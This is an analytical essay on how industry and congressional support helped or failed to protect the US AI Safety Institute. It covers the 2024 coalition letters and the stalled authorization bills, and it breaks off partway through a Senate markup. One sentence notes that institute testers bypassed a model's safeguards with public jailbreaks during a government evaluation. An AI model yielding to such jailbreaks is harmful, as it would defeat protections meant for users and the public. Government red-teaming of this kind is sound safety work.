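# Industry and congressional support as protection for young AI safety bodies

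## How outside supporters can protect a government agency

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests advanced AI models and writes guidelines for the people who build and use them. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that by December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, and senators of both parties spoke well of the government's work in this area. The office still exists, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, and its priorities changed too. According to an old theory of bureaucracy, agencies survive by building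 coalitions of outside supporters. That theory fits the office's survival reasonably well, but it fits the loss of its original name and emphasis less well, since the same supporters had backed the office when it had both.

### An office without a law of its own

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST had about 3,400 employees when Bloomberg Government profiled it. It measures things and writes standards. It does not regulate, which helps explain why it has admirers in both parties and has long had good relations with companies.

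The institute also relied on voluntary cooperation. No company had to hand over a model, and the institute could not delay a release. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), a commentary defending the institute, lists what its staff did in the first year or so. They gathered a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. In August 2024 they signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave them access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of that year they had published evaluations of one model from each company. In the Anthropic test, they got around the model's safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

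Most federal agencies rest on two kinds of law. An authorization establishes an agency or programme and sets its duties, while an appropriation provides money for a fiscal year. Congress passes the two separately, so it sometimes authorizes a programme but never funds it, or funds, within a larger account, an office that no authorization mentions. The institute began as such an office. It relied on NIST's money and a Commerce Department decision, and much of NIST's new AI agenda came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The industry groups wanted Congress to codify the institute, which means writing an existing body into an authorization.

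One commerce secretary can set up an office inside NIST, and the next can rename it, give it other work or close it without a vote in Congress. Executive orders are just as easy to reverse. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and told officials to review, within 180 days, every action that agencies had taken under it. That March, a Brookings commentary still described the institute as established "on a temporary basis". A statute makes such changes harder. A president who wants to abolish an agency that Congress has authorized normally needs Congress to repeal the law, and an official who drops the tasks in the statute has to answer to the committee that wrote them and perhaps to a court. But authorization does not provide money for staff, so the commentary recommended that Congress provide both permanent authorization and adequate funding.

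### Power that the law does not supply

The American political scientist Norton Long argued in a 1949 essay, "Power and Administration", that legal authority and a budget do not give an administrator enough power to carry out a programme. In a country with disciplined parties, the governing majority supplies the rest. American parties were too loose for that, so administrators had to seek support from legislators, organised interests and the people they served. Long accepted this as how a government of divided powers got things done. *Whither Power in Public Administration?* (Durant, 2015) reviewed the essay's legacy and found support for its argument, along with important refinements. In Durant's judgment, Long's claim that competition among agencies would increase coordination across government has held up poorly, and the pluralism Long defended produced a bias towards special interests.

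*A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) summarises Francis Rourke's account of agency power in his textbook *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Public Policy*. In Rourke's account, an agency draws power from its expertise and its constituency, while leadership and "organizational vitality" (roughly, the energy its staff bring to the job) separate strong agencies from weak ones. Here, a constituency means the companies, groups and legislators outside an agency who want it to exist and will act on its behalf.

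Rourke thought a constituency's size, geographic spread, and intensity of feeling all mattered. Spread counts because members of Congress represent places. Ellison cites a comparison of natural-resource agencies in which the Forest Service had strong political support, while the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds water projects in the West, lacked it because it operated in too little of the country. Size and intensity often don't go together. Millions of people can approve of an agency and never write a letter about it, while a much smaller number of ranchers will fight hard to keep their grazing fees low.

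Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of federal departments between 1862 and 1928, puts more weight on reputation. Carpenter asked why officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won room to run programmes they had devised themselves when officials at Interior mostly did not. He argues that the successful officials had shown they could do things nobody else in government could do, and that they had ties to many different groups, so no single patron controlled them. Politicians then deferred to programmes they had never asked for, because opposing them would have been too politically damaging. On Carpenter's account, a varied constituency is more useful than a merely large one, since it is harder to portray as a faction and harder for one of its members to control.

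These writers describe the same mechanism, which starts when an agency provides something that particular people value, such as a dam, a subsidy, or a test result that a company can show its customers. Those people have a reason to learn where the benefit comes from and to watch for threats to it. If they belong to a farm federation or a trade association, its staff watch for them. When a threat appears, they write, testify and telephone, above all to the legislators who control the agency's statute and budget. A legislator who hears from enough of them, or from a few influential constituents, has something to lose by supporting the attack. The president or secretary behind the attack needs that legislator's vote on other business, and so gives up, settles for less, or expects this resistance and never begins.

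When President Carter tried to cut back federal water projects in 1977, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation (despite its narrow western base) resisted by mobilising the people who stood to gain from the projects. In *Measuring Organizational Power*, Meier (1980) cites the episode as evidence that presidents cannot easily cut agencies off from their clients. The Environmental Protection Agency had more diffuse support. The general public rallied to it after the Reagan administration cut its budget and staff, and Ellison credits this support with eventually reversing the administration's course.

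Brookings published the argument that independent testing by the AI Safety Institute would reassure customers, much as the rankings of facial recognition software that NIST has run since 2017 help buyers compare products. That benefit is plausible, but it was still mostly a promise at the end of 2024, when the institute had published two evaluations. A farmer whose subsidy stops is poorer the same season, whereas a company that lost the institute would lose the prospect of good testing standards in a few years' time, and it may well have other ways of getting what it wants from the government.

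### What the Tennessee Valley Authority paid for its friends

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study of what an agency gives up in return for outside support. It examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency created in May 1933, when President Roosevelt signed the TVA Act. Teaching American History's *Happy 90th Birthday Tennessee Valley Authority* puts average annual income in the valley at that time at $639, against about $1,500 nationally. Congress made the TVA a public corporation outside any department and gave it duties ranging from flood control and electricity to soil erosion and malaria.

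The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had enemies from the start. Private utilities disliked public power, construction companies wanted the work that the TVA kept for its own workforce, and other agencies wanted its soil and parks programmes. Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's interior secretary, tried to fold its work into the Interior Department. Its three directors made things worse by fighting one another, and Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* follows their quarrel to its peak in 1938. David Lilienthal, the director who won, answered the TVA's rivals by arguing that the agency was democracy at the grass roots, a partnership with the people of the valley that no Washington department could imitate. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* calls this propaganda but also credits it with saving the TVA from absorption into a cabinet department.

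Selznick examined how the TVA's grass-roots approach worked in practice. The agency ran its farm programme through the valley's land-grant colleges, the state institutions that taught agriculture, and their extension services. The extension services' county agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers and had many supporters in Congress. The TVA's directors let these organisations run the farm programme and so gained allies who would defend the agency in Washington, including its electric power programme, which its enemies most wanted to stop.

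The farm programme changed to suit them. The TVA and the colleges did little to promote soil conservation districts, which belonged to a rival federal programme, and these districts formed more slowly in the valley than in much of the rest of the country. The TVA's agricultural staff also fought a policy of keeping a protective belt of publicly owned land around the reservoirs. Tenants and Black farmers got little from the programme. At least one of the original directors had never much wanted programmes for them, because such programmes would have provoked the large landowners.

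Selznick used the term cooptation for the process by which an organisation under pressure takes outside interests into its decision-making in order to survive. Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, argue that later scholars read Selznick's book too selectively, and they return to its distinction between formal and informal cooptation. Officials who really share power with an outside group do it informally, because they could not easily defend the arrangement in public. Officials who want legitimacy do it formally, through committees and memberships, and give away very little power. Selznick described formal cooptation as sharing the "burdens of and responsibility for power, rather than power itself", a passage Loyola University Chicago quotes in an account of the valley's local associations. If that is right, influence over the AI Safety Institute is more likely to be found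 in private conversations between a few large companies and the Commerce Department than in the institute's 280-member consortium.

Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA, describes its early history as one of political conflict and "ruthless domination", whereas Selznick had described an organisation adapting to its surroundings. Asterisk points out that the TVA's managers shared parks, libraries and other side programmes with local partners but kept firm control of engineering, hiring and accounting. They may have given up the outlying parts of the mission to protect the core, and that may have been a sensible bargain, though the tenant farmers had no part in making it.

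An agency can also lose control of its core work to its supporters. Rourke warned, in a passage Ellison quotes, that an agency may lean on a client group until the group "acquires a veto power over many of the agency's major decisions". The federal Grazing Service, which became the Bureau of Land Management, failed to regulate grazing effectively because it depended on ranchers for information and had to deal with their representatives in Congress. Forest Service rangers faced similar local pressures but mostly withstood them, because they shared strong professional norms and their superiors moved them often, so they formed fewer local attachments. Both agencies later found that managing land for several uses, and so for several kinds of client, let them play one group off against another, which is close to Carpenter's point about varied networks.

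### Existence, budget and mission

Selznick's account of the TVA shows why survival alone is too coarse a measure to be useful. The TVA kept its existence and independence, but its farm programme came to serve different people. A constituency might protect an agency's existence, budget or mission, and it can succeed at one while failing at another or quietly undermining it. A reorientation is a change in what an agency works on and for whom, while the agency itself continues.

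Meier shows that an agency can have money without much freedom to act. In the 1970s the Social Security Administration was very good at getting resources from Congress but had almost no discretion in using them, because detailed legislation constrained it. The National Institutes of Health had both resources and discretion. By the middle of the decade, the Selective Service, which ran the military draft, had neither. A study that recorded only whether agencies existed would have scored all three the same.

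Mission is the hardest of these to observe, because officials can change an agency's language without changing its work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that an agency's "critical tasks", the things its front-line staff do, were very resistant to change, and that this was why governments could reorganise so often with so little effect on citizens. The standard example is the Army Corps of Engineers. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Corps adopted environmental goals, built new structures and let the public take part in its decisions. Ellison reports that researchers who studied these changes found them real in some respects, but the Corps went on developing water resources as before, with some projects delayed or modified. A new name or mission statement is therefore weak evidence about an agency's work, even when the name adds the word "environment"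 or drops the word "safety". What the staff test, what they publish and who uses it are better evidence.

### Five questions for any agency under attack

Taken together, these writers give an outsider five things to ask.

1. How broad is the support? A list of a hundred signatories from one industry and one city is narrower than it looks. Variety counts, and so does geography, because legislators answer to districts.

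2. How intense is it? A joint letter costs each signatory very little. Testifying in person costs more, and spending a favour that the organisation could have used for something else costs more still.

3. Can the supporters impose a cost on whoever attacks the agency? Votes, campaign money and the power to stall other legislation all qualify. AI companies could in principle refuse to take part in voluntary testing, but that would mostly hurt the institute they were trying to defend.

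4. Do they want the same mission as the agency? The Farm Bureau and the TVA's planners both wanted a TVA. They did not want the same one.

5. Does the support reach the person who decides? An agency's political principals are the elected and appointed officials who can direct it: the president, the department's secretary and Congress. Support in Congress is worth most when the attacker needs Congress to act.

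The last of these is especially awkward for a body without a statute. In the classic cases, opponents needed the legislature to repeal the agency's statute or at least cut its appropriation, and organised clients are strongest in the legislature. In December 2024, Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, and Martin Heinrich, the caucus's Democratic leader, spoke warmly of NIST, the institute's parent agency. Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate commerce committee, was a likely critic, and Bloomberg Government noted that he vocally opposed Biden's order. But none of the three senators would have a vote if a commerce secretary decided to rename an office inside NIST.

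Every agency eventually needs a new appropriation, so both the president's opponents and allies in Congress get a say in its funding. But a legislator can fund an office while leaving its work entirely to the department's secretary.

### Is the argument circular?

A sceptic could object that no outcome would disprove the theory, because if an agency survives, it must have had supporters, and if it dies, they must have been too few or too timid. Ellison makes a version of this complaint about Rourke. Agencies influence their clients, clients influence committees, and committees influence agencies, so the theorist ends up "using influence to explain influence". Ellison proposes treating autonomy, rather than power, as the outcome, and defines it as an agency's undisputed control of its own field. An observer can then check whether the agency kept elected officials at a distance, resisted takeover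 by other agencies, and avoided tasks it did not want.

That resolves only part of the argument. Ellison also writes that even the most obscure agencies must have some constituency support, since otherwise they would get no appropriations and would cease to exist. The sceptic objects to this inference because support that is inferred from an agency's survival cannot also explain that survival.

Researchers can test whether support protects agencies by measuring it separately, from what people did and said, and then checking whether it goes with the outcome. Meier did this for all 127 federal agencies that operated from 1970 through 1975 and had at least 200 employees. The measure of support drew heavily on hearings of the House Appropriations Committee. Meier counted the groups and members of Congress who testified for each agency and scored how strongly they spoke, giving three points for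 testimony on behalf of the agency itself, two for testimony about a single programme, and negative points for hostile testimony. Groups that appeared in person counted as more committed than groups that sent written statements. Meier also used the share of an agency's staff who worked outside Washington to estimate how dispersed its clients were, and polls on public spending to measure general approval.

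Agencies with stronger support were more powerful, as Rourke predicted, and support and staff cohesion had the largest direct effects of the four factors Meier tested. When Meier split power into its parts, support and expertise were associated with autonomy but had almost no effect on an agency's ability to obtain money, staff and new legislation. The reverse was true of leadership and cohesion. Meier concluded that an agency that tries to raise its budget by courting clients will probably fail. General public approval explained little. If the pattern holds, outside groups are better at protecting an agency's decisions from political interference than at increasing its budget.

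That may rely too heavily on an early study. Meier checked the two outcome measures against the opinions of 22 specialists, who rated 20 bureaus in the Department of Agriculture. The resources measure correlated moderately with their ratings (0.53). Support seemed to matter for autonomy, but that measure barely correlated with the ratings (0.17). The support index also includes whether an agency can hand out contracts, which agencies do to attract supporters, so even this study does not fully separate cause from effect. Every agency in the sample lasted through the whole period, so the results cannot show whether support helps agencies survive. Answering that requires counts of the agencies that died, which other scholars have since made. The young AI Safety Institute would also have been too small for Meier's sample.

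The same discipline works for a single case if the evidence of support predates the outcome, as it does for the institute. Companies and trade groups signed requests in 2024, before anyone knew who would be running the Commerce Department the following year, and legislators sponsored bills or declined to. Those records show who wanted the institute, how much effort they spent on it and what they asked Congress to protect. They don't show whether the supporters caused what happened next, since a new administration might have kept the office for its own reasons. But the theory can still be tested. It would be in doubt if the office had closed even though many supporters had worked hard for it, or if officials had kept it for purposes that its supporters had no part in.

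## The coalition letters of 2024

Outside groups wrote to Congress on behalf of the institute three times in 2024, asking for money in April and for a law in July and October. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards, helped to organise all three letters. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of large technology companies, signed the first and led the other two with ARI. The lists of signers are the best record of who supported the institute before the presidential election that November.

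### What the signers asked for

The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published the letter of April 23, which it had organised with ARI, the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, the Center for AI Safety and the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge. The letter's 88 signers asked the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees, and of the subcommittees that write NIST's budget, for the full $47.7 million increase that NIST had requested for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal year 2025. The increase was for NIST's AI work in general, so the institute would have received only part of it.

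The signers welcomed the $10 million that Congress had just set aside to establish the institute. But Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, and many of the agency's buildings were in such poor repair that researchers had to improvise. The signers mainly argued that no framework for governing AI could work without standards and test methods, and that NIST had a century-long reputation for producing these impartially. They described NIST's request as money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", although NIST does not regulate.

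ARI and ITI sent the second letter on July 29, two days before the Senate commerce committee was due to consider a bill on the institute. ARI's executive director announced it in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). The letter went to Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz, the senior Democrat and Republican on that committee, and to their counterparts on the House science committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. The signers asked all four to prioritize authorizing the institute within NIST.

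This time they made a more commercial case. They cited a survey in which about half of small businesses named data privacy and uncertainty over regulation as barriers to adopting AI. They argued that companies outside the technology industry often can't develop their own ways of testing AI systems, so voluntary public standards would make adoption less risky. They pointed to NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide that some companies use to set themselves apart from competitors. They also told the committees that NIST has no regulatory authority and that a statute would ensure companies of all sizes kept a voice in writing the standards. Without such a body, they said, the United States might lose its lead to other countries.

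The July letter did not name a bill. But the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic majority issued a press release the same day, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, which described the signers as urging passage of the Future of AI Innovation Act, written by Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young. After the committee approved the bill, the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican cosponsor, listed the letter under endorsements in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*. The sponsors could now show colleagues that they had the support of OpenAI, Meta and the National Retail Federation, whatever each signer thought of the bill's details.

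By October 21 committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorize the institute, so ARI and ITI wrote to the party leaders who control what reaches the floor: Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. SIIA (2024), a software trade association that had joined the coalition, published the letter. The signers named both bills and asked the leaders to agree on a final version before the session ended and to fund it. Neither bill became law. The signers argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes and might write the rules, and that a law would give NIST's work "much needed certainty". They no longer mentioned small businesses or offered reassurance about regulation. For the first time they asked specifically for "pre-deployment testing", testing a model before its developer releases it.

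In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "an easy, bipartisan step" and the most important AI policy that Congress could pass before the end of the year.

### Who joined and who left

The July letter had 49 signers and the October letter had 66.

| Kind of signer | July | October | Examples |
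|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI models | 7 | 10 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta; Anthropic and Google from October |
| Other companies | 11 | 24 | Salesforce, Palo Alto Networks; Intel and Cisco from October |
| Defense contractors | 1 | 3 | Palantir; Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Information Technology from October |
| Investors | 2 | 2 | SV Angel, A.Capital |
| Trade associations | 4 | 7 | ITI, BSA; TechNet and SIIA from October |
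| Universities | 4 | 3 | Carnegie Mellon, Drexel |
| AI safety groups | 10 | 8 | Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice |
| Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups | 2 | 1 | Public Knowledge |
| Other non-profits | 8 | 8 | Federation of American Scientists, Institute for Progress |
| **Total** | **49** | **66** | |

Industry came to dominate the coalition as it grew. Companies, investors and trade associations supplied 24 of the 49 signatures in July and 45 of the 66 in October. Of the 28 organisations that signed in October but not in July, 22 were companies, though five of those had also signed in April. The 11 that dropped out after July were mostly professional societies, non-profits and smaller firms. Some of the labels used here are debatable, but any reasonable sorting would show the same change. ARI and a research centre at Berkeley count as safety groups, several of the "other companies"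 also sell to the military, and EleutherAI, one of the developers, is a non-profit.

The civil-liberties groups left even earlier. In April the signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Fight for the Future, Public Citizen and the technology centre of the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition. None of them signed in July or October. It is unclear from the lists whether these groups declined or the organisers stopped asking them. By the third letter, Public Knowledge was the only such group left, and the coalition had lost the members most likely to object if the government dropped work on discrimination or privacy.

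Support among the leading AI developers grew over the year. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed all three letters, Meta joined in July, and Google and Anthropic joined in October, two months after Anthropic had signed its testing agreement with the institute. But xAI, Nvidia, Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed none of the letters, and Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests models, signed only the letter requesting money. Not signing is weak evidence of hostility to the institute. In February, NIST (2024) listed Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI as founding members of the institute's consortium. Companies also have a reason to let others lobby for public standards, since they can use the standards either way.

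That consortium was the obvious place to look for broader support, but the organisers recruited only part of it. Thirty-six of the October signers were founding members, but more than 200 organisations had joined by then. Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic, Pfizer and Deere & Company were members but signed none of the letters. The July signers had said the institute would help AI users like these. Apart from the National Retail Federation, which signed all three letters, those making the case for adoption were mostly companies that sell technology.

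The coalition could also have been geographically broader. Cruz represents Texas, Lucas represents Oklahoma, and Jerry Moran, the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that funds NIST, represents Kansas. The consortium included Texas A&M, Rice, two institutes at the University of Oklahoma, Wichita State and the state of Kansas's technology office, but none of them signed. Public institutions may have to be careful about lobbying. The coalition was not confined to the coasts, since large technology companies employ people in many states, but it included no university from the three legislators' home states.

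### What each group wanted from the institute

The model developers wanted a technical counterpart in government that could not punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic already had one by October, and without it they would have had to deal with a less familiar office or with rules that other parts of government might write. Companies that sell AI tools to businesses wanted customers to trust them. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a collection of statements by consortium members, Adobe's director of ethical innovation argued that AI systems must earn trust to be "commercially viable". Defense contractors may have hoped for accepted tests that they could show to government buyers, and universities may have hoped for research partnerships.

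A few small firms had a more direct stake. BABL AI audits AI systems, and Trustible sells software for managing AI risks, so well-known federal standards would give both something to check their clients against. Of the signatories, these two most resemble Rourke's ranchers, but they are very small, and BABL AI did not sign in October.

The safety groups wanted more than voluntary standards. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks, signed all three letters. In the *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), its director welcomed the Senate bill's plans for testing biological, cyber and nuclear risks but objected that purely voluntary standards would not protect the public. He argued that if companies could ignore best practices, some would cut corners to release a product first. The industry signers saw the voluntary approach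 as one of the institute's attractions.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), which compares the two bills clause by clause, shows a similar disagreement. The group, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wanted the new body to test models itself, including by attacking their safeguards, as well as write standards for others. It thought the bills' limits on special hiring, 15 people in the House version and 30 in the Senate version, were much too low. It was especially worried by a House provision that would have stopped federal and state governments from regulating a company on the basis of what it had told NIST. It also warned that letting a private foundation raise money for the new body might encourage "corporate capture".

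The Future of Life Institute signed in April, when the organisers asked for money, and in July, when they asked for authorization in general terms. It did not sign in October, when they praised both bills by name, possibly because it objected to the House provision. The same provision would have reassured a company considering handing over an unreleased model.

The House bill would also have called the new body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate's "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" because it matched the names of similar bodies abroad. Every organisation that signed in October, including the safety groups, asked Congress to act on both bills, which showed that the coalition would accept a name without the word "safety". The House bill still listed safety among the body's research subjects, and the Future of Life Institute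 rated the House version's mission as the more safety-focused of the two, so accepting the name did not imply indifference to safety.

Most of the reasons in the July letter would have applied equally to an office less concerned with catastrophic risk. An institute that only wrote voluntary guidelines for business could still encourage adoption and compete with foreign standards bodies. The October request for pre-deployment testing came closer to what the safety groups cared about, but the phrase doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what should happen after a bad result. The wording was loose enough for both Meta and Encode Justice to sign, which enlarged the coalition but weakened its defence of any particular mission.

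### How much the support cost

Signing a joint letter takes very little effort. Someone in a company's policy office reads a page or two, perhaps asks a lawyer, and agrees to add the company's name. The company doesn't have to promise money or threaten to oppose a legislator who refuses, and with 65 other signatories it is unlikely to attract much criticism. The same interest can also appear more than once. Microsoft signed in October under its own name and again through GitHub, which it owns. Meier ranked written statements below testimony in person, and a joint letter takes even less effort than a statement an organisation writes itself.

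Some supporters endorsed the Senate bill separately. Two days after the April letter, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sent the bill's four original sponsors its *Letter in Support of the "The Future of AI Innovation Act"* (2024). OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill in the week of the committee vote, as Watson (2024) reported in *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*, though it endorsed two other Senate bills at the same time.

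Lobbying costs more than signing a letter. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that the number of organisations lobbying in Washington on AI rose by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those doing more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $230,000 on lobbying between July and September. Its report to the Senate disclosed that it employed two lobbyists with experience in senior government jobs, who worked on the bill that funds the Commerce Department, among other issues (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). This is the clearest sign that one of the organisers put real effort behind the request for money, but the $230,000 covers all of ARI's lobbying, and the report does not mention the institute.

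Large companies' reports are harder to interpret. IBM's report for the last quarter of 2024 names the institute among budget issues that also include semiconductor incentives and quantum computing. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, examined such disclosures and found that companies bundle so many subjects together that nobody can tell which ones their lobbyists pressed and which they barely mentioned. One of its examples is a late 2024 report showing that Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, privacy and several other matters. These reports would not show whether a company had used a favour on the institute at the expense of its other business in Congress.

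The staff time that organisations gave the consortium is better evidence than the coalition letters that they valued the institute's work. NIST's call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required them to sign a research agreement and expected them to contribute expertise, along with models, data, equipment or space for visiting researchers. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). By December the consortium had more than 290 members, who met in person for the first time at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes their work on subjects such as how to test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

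But in return for that time, members could learn what NIST was planning and influence standards they might later have to meet. A company would want that from whichever office wrote the standards. Membership also gave them little control over the group's purpose. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. This fits what Selznick called formal cooptation, in which an agency shares the work with members but keeps the power.

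ARI and the trade associations were the most persistent supporters. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), the Office of Senator Todd Young published five statements of support for a new version of the Senate bill. Four came from organisations that had signed in October 2024: ARI, SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation and SeedAI, a non-profit. None came from an AI developer. Developers may have supported the bill privately or through SIIA, but few seem to have made it a public priority.

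### Who could act on the letters

The signers had little means of punishing a legislator who ignored them, and the largest companies had good reasons not to try. Cruz, who received the July letter, was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation that matters to them. He later proposed an AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes ITI, SIIA, TechNet, Meta, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, all of which had asked for the institute's authorization in October 2024. It also includes Andreessen Horowitz, which had not. Supporting both the institute and the framework was consistent, since a company can want voluntary federal standards and fewer binding rules. But organisations that needed Cruz's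 help to reduce binding rules were unlikely to fight him over the institute.

All three letters went to Congress, which could provide money and a statute, and which alone could protect the institute from a future president. Two weeks before the election, ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told TechCrunch, in an article that mesazona (2024) reposted, that repealing Biden's executive order would dismantle the institute, and that Donald Trump had promised to repeal it. He argued that authorization would preserve the institute whoever won.

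Before Congress returned for the last weeks of its session, the Center for AI Policy published *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. The group warned that without a law, the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or eliminate it by a simple administrative decision.

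## The 2024 bills and why they did not pass

In 2024, Congress considered two bills that would have enacted the law the institute's supporters were asking for. A House committee approved one and a Senate committee approved the other, both by voice vote, but neither bill reached the floor. Their wording shows which later changes to the institute a law could have prevented.

### What the bills would have set up

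Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate commerce committee, introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on April 18. Her first cosponsors were the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper. By December, the Republicans Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds had joined them, along with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. The bill covered more than the institute, including public datasets, prize competitions and research on new materials.

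The April version gave the institute a director, appointed by the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST, with authority to hire staff, sign contracts and accept gifts. It listed twenty functions, including research on the safety, explainability and privacy of AI models, and ways for agencies to track incidents in which AI caused harm.

Cantwell and Young offered the committee a shorter substitute for the April bill. It had seven functions and a single mission, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It dropped the director, the incident tracking and the research on safety and privacy. It also replaced the request for guidelines on "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI with one for best practices on "reliable and secure" development and use. In the section establishing the institute, the word "safety" appeared only in the names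 of the institute and its consortium. The changes look like concessions to sceptics, though the sponsors may just have wanted a tighter bill.

The substitute kept the tests for dangerous capabilities but no longer assigned them to the institute. The April version had put the institute's director in charge of voluntary tests of companies' large models. Under the substitute, the under secretary and the secretary of energy would have run a joint testing programme, which their two departments could have carried out without the institute. The programme would have given priority to threats such as AI that can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make biological or nuclear weapons.

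Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Ted Lieu (D-CA), who led the House task force on AI, introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, on September 9. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren joined them, and the House Science Committee approved the bill with amendments two days later. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI among the bill's endorsers. Scale AI had signed only the April letter about money, so the letters understate its support for the institute.

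| | Senate bill, as the committee approved it | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Duties | Seven functions, including assessing AI systems, supporting adversarial testing, protecting training systems from attack and detecting AI-generated content | May evaluate models, research ways of measuring them and advise agencies; the under secretary must support research on safety risks and assess threats to economic and national security |
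| Head | Not specified | The under secretary or a designee |
| Money | None for the institute | $10 million authorized, for fiscal year 2025 only |
| Technical experts NIST may hire outside the normal process | 30, until the end of 2035 | The existing 15, until 2029 |
| Regular report to Congress | Yearly, on what consortium members contributed | Yearly, on the body's budget, goals and priorities |
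| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the joint testing programme | Six years after enactment |

Both bills made participation voluntary and gave NIST no new enforcement powers. The House bill also specified that no company had to share its data. The Senate bill would have limited access to material a company marked as confidential to the institute and that company, and would have exempted the material from Freedom of Information Act requests. The Future of Life Institute wanted an exception to let the institute share findings relevant to national security with the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

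### The markup of July 31

The Senate committee pulled the bill from its May markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The day before the July session, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) attributed further delays to policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts, and reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments. Debating them all could have taken hours that the other senators did not want to spend.

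Cruz proposed one of those amendments without any cosponsors. It would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations arising from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and from similar documents, and a requirement that Congress approve every major AI rule the Commerce Department issued.

A separate Cruz amendment would have rescinded Biden's order outright. The committee rejected it 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The Republicans sponsoring the institute's bill therefore voted with Cruz on the order that had set much of the institute's agenda. They evidently thought that the office could do without the order, or that they lost nothing by voting with their party on an amendment that would fail anyway.

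Cruz also wanted both chambers of Congress to approve any international agreement on AI policy before the government signed it. The proposal failed on a roll call, and Young was the only Republican to vote against it. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) also describes the defeat of an amendment to remove environmental impact assessments that the bill supposedly required of AI developers. The version the committee approved contains no such requirement.

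Two of Cruz's amendments succeeded. The committee adopted one by voice vote that would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to direct every federal agency not to promote any of thirteen ideas, mostly about race and sex. Several were about AI, including the ideas that designers should build systems "in an equitable way" that prevents unequal effects on protected groups and that developers should assess such effects before releasing a product.

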